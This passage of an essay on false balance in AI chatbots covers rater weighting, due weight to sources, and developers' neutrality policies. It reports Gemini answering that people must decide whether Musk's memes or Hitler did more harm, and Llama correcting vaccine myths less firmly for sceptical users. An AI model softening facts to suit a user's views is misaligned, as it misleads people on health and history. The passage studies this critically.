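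A developer could mix in questions with known answers and give more weight to raters who do well on them. The New York University researchers got their best results by using only people with high political knowledge. Whoever chooses the test questions and the correct answers would then decide how much each rater's judgment counts. That choice would be politically sensitive. Allen and colleagues found that people who preferred the Democratic Party agreed more with the fact-checkers, so weighting a pooled panel by record could shift influence towards Democrats.

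Weighting raters only within their own side would avoid that shift, because each side's score would still count equally. But it would make the scores noisier. If only a quarter of raters qualified, the smallest detectable difference on a single issue in PARETO would rise from about 0.09 to 0.17. The known answers also have to come from outside the system, unlike the results that Community Notes has used to filter its raters.

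Wikipedia's editors follow a policy of due weight, giving views space in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. Some broadcasters have adopted a similar principle for science. Koehler quotes guidance from the BBC's former governing body that journalists should establish where scientific agreement lies and "make that clear to audiences". A developer could have a model search a set of approved sources and give each view space in proportion to its support in them.

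Due weight, which gives each view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, is probably the best guide on factual questions, and it doesn't depend on how many raters believe something. The developer has to choose the sources, though, and people who distrust universities or major newspapers will reject the list. A view can also be more prominent than the evidence warrants if the press has covered the topic with false balance. On value questions, due weight would favour whatever opinions are common among people who publish, so approval ratings from both sides seem a better guide.

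### What models and their developers do now

A well-known failure came in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more. As Hall recounts, Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. Google soon fixed that particular problem.

More recent tests suggest that a user's scepticism doesn't always push models into false balance. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three open models. On climate, strong scepticism from the user made Llama assert the scientific consensus almost three times as often. Qwen also asserted it more, but in a softer tone, and Mistral hardly reacted. Vaccines were a worrying exception, because Llama corrected myths less firmly when the user was sceptical. In a five-turn conversation about climate, Llama also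 became less firm about the facts, though firmer in correcting myths. These models are small and old by late-2026 standards, so the results may not hold for leading chatbots.

The prompt's format also matters. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), researchers told models to answer yes or no, and balanced reasoning appeared in at most 11% of responses and usually in none. The models still tended to avoid a direct answer on abortion and LGBT rights. Neither test used a model trained on equal approval, so neither shows whether that training would make false balance more common.

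Developers' published policies call for both accuracy and balance. OpenAI says its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, has them avoid pushing an agenda and default to objectivity. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a summary of the 2025 version by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level rule, which means a user can ask for something else. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* objects that the "important context" OpenAI wants its models to give can't be separated from controversy.

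Anthropic calls its aim even-handedness. In its post on measuring bias in Claude, it says Claude should be accurate on every topic and represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. This standard comes closer to addressing false balance directly, because how Claude treats a question depends on the state of the evidence. Someone at Anthropic still has to judge whether a consensus exists, or train Claude to judge it.

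OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests could reward false balance if their designers chose the wrong questions. OpenAI's test counts one-sided coverage of contested topics as bias, according to a 2025 article, *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*. If OpenAI listed the cause of global warming as contested, a model would lose points for describing the evidence correctly. Anthropic's paired prompts are reasonable for arguments about gun control, but a model shouldn't treat a request to explain why vaccines cause autism the same way as a request to explain why they don't.

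Hall proposes that developers publish when a model defaults to neutrality, when it states a conclusion as fact, and how they audited those choices. Outside organisations could then check whether a developer had followed its own procedure, without having to agree with every conclusion.
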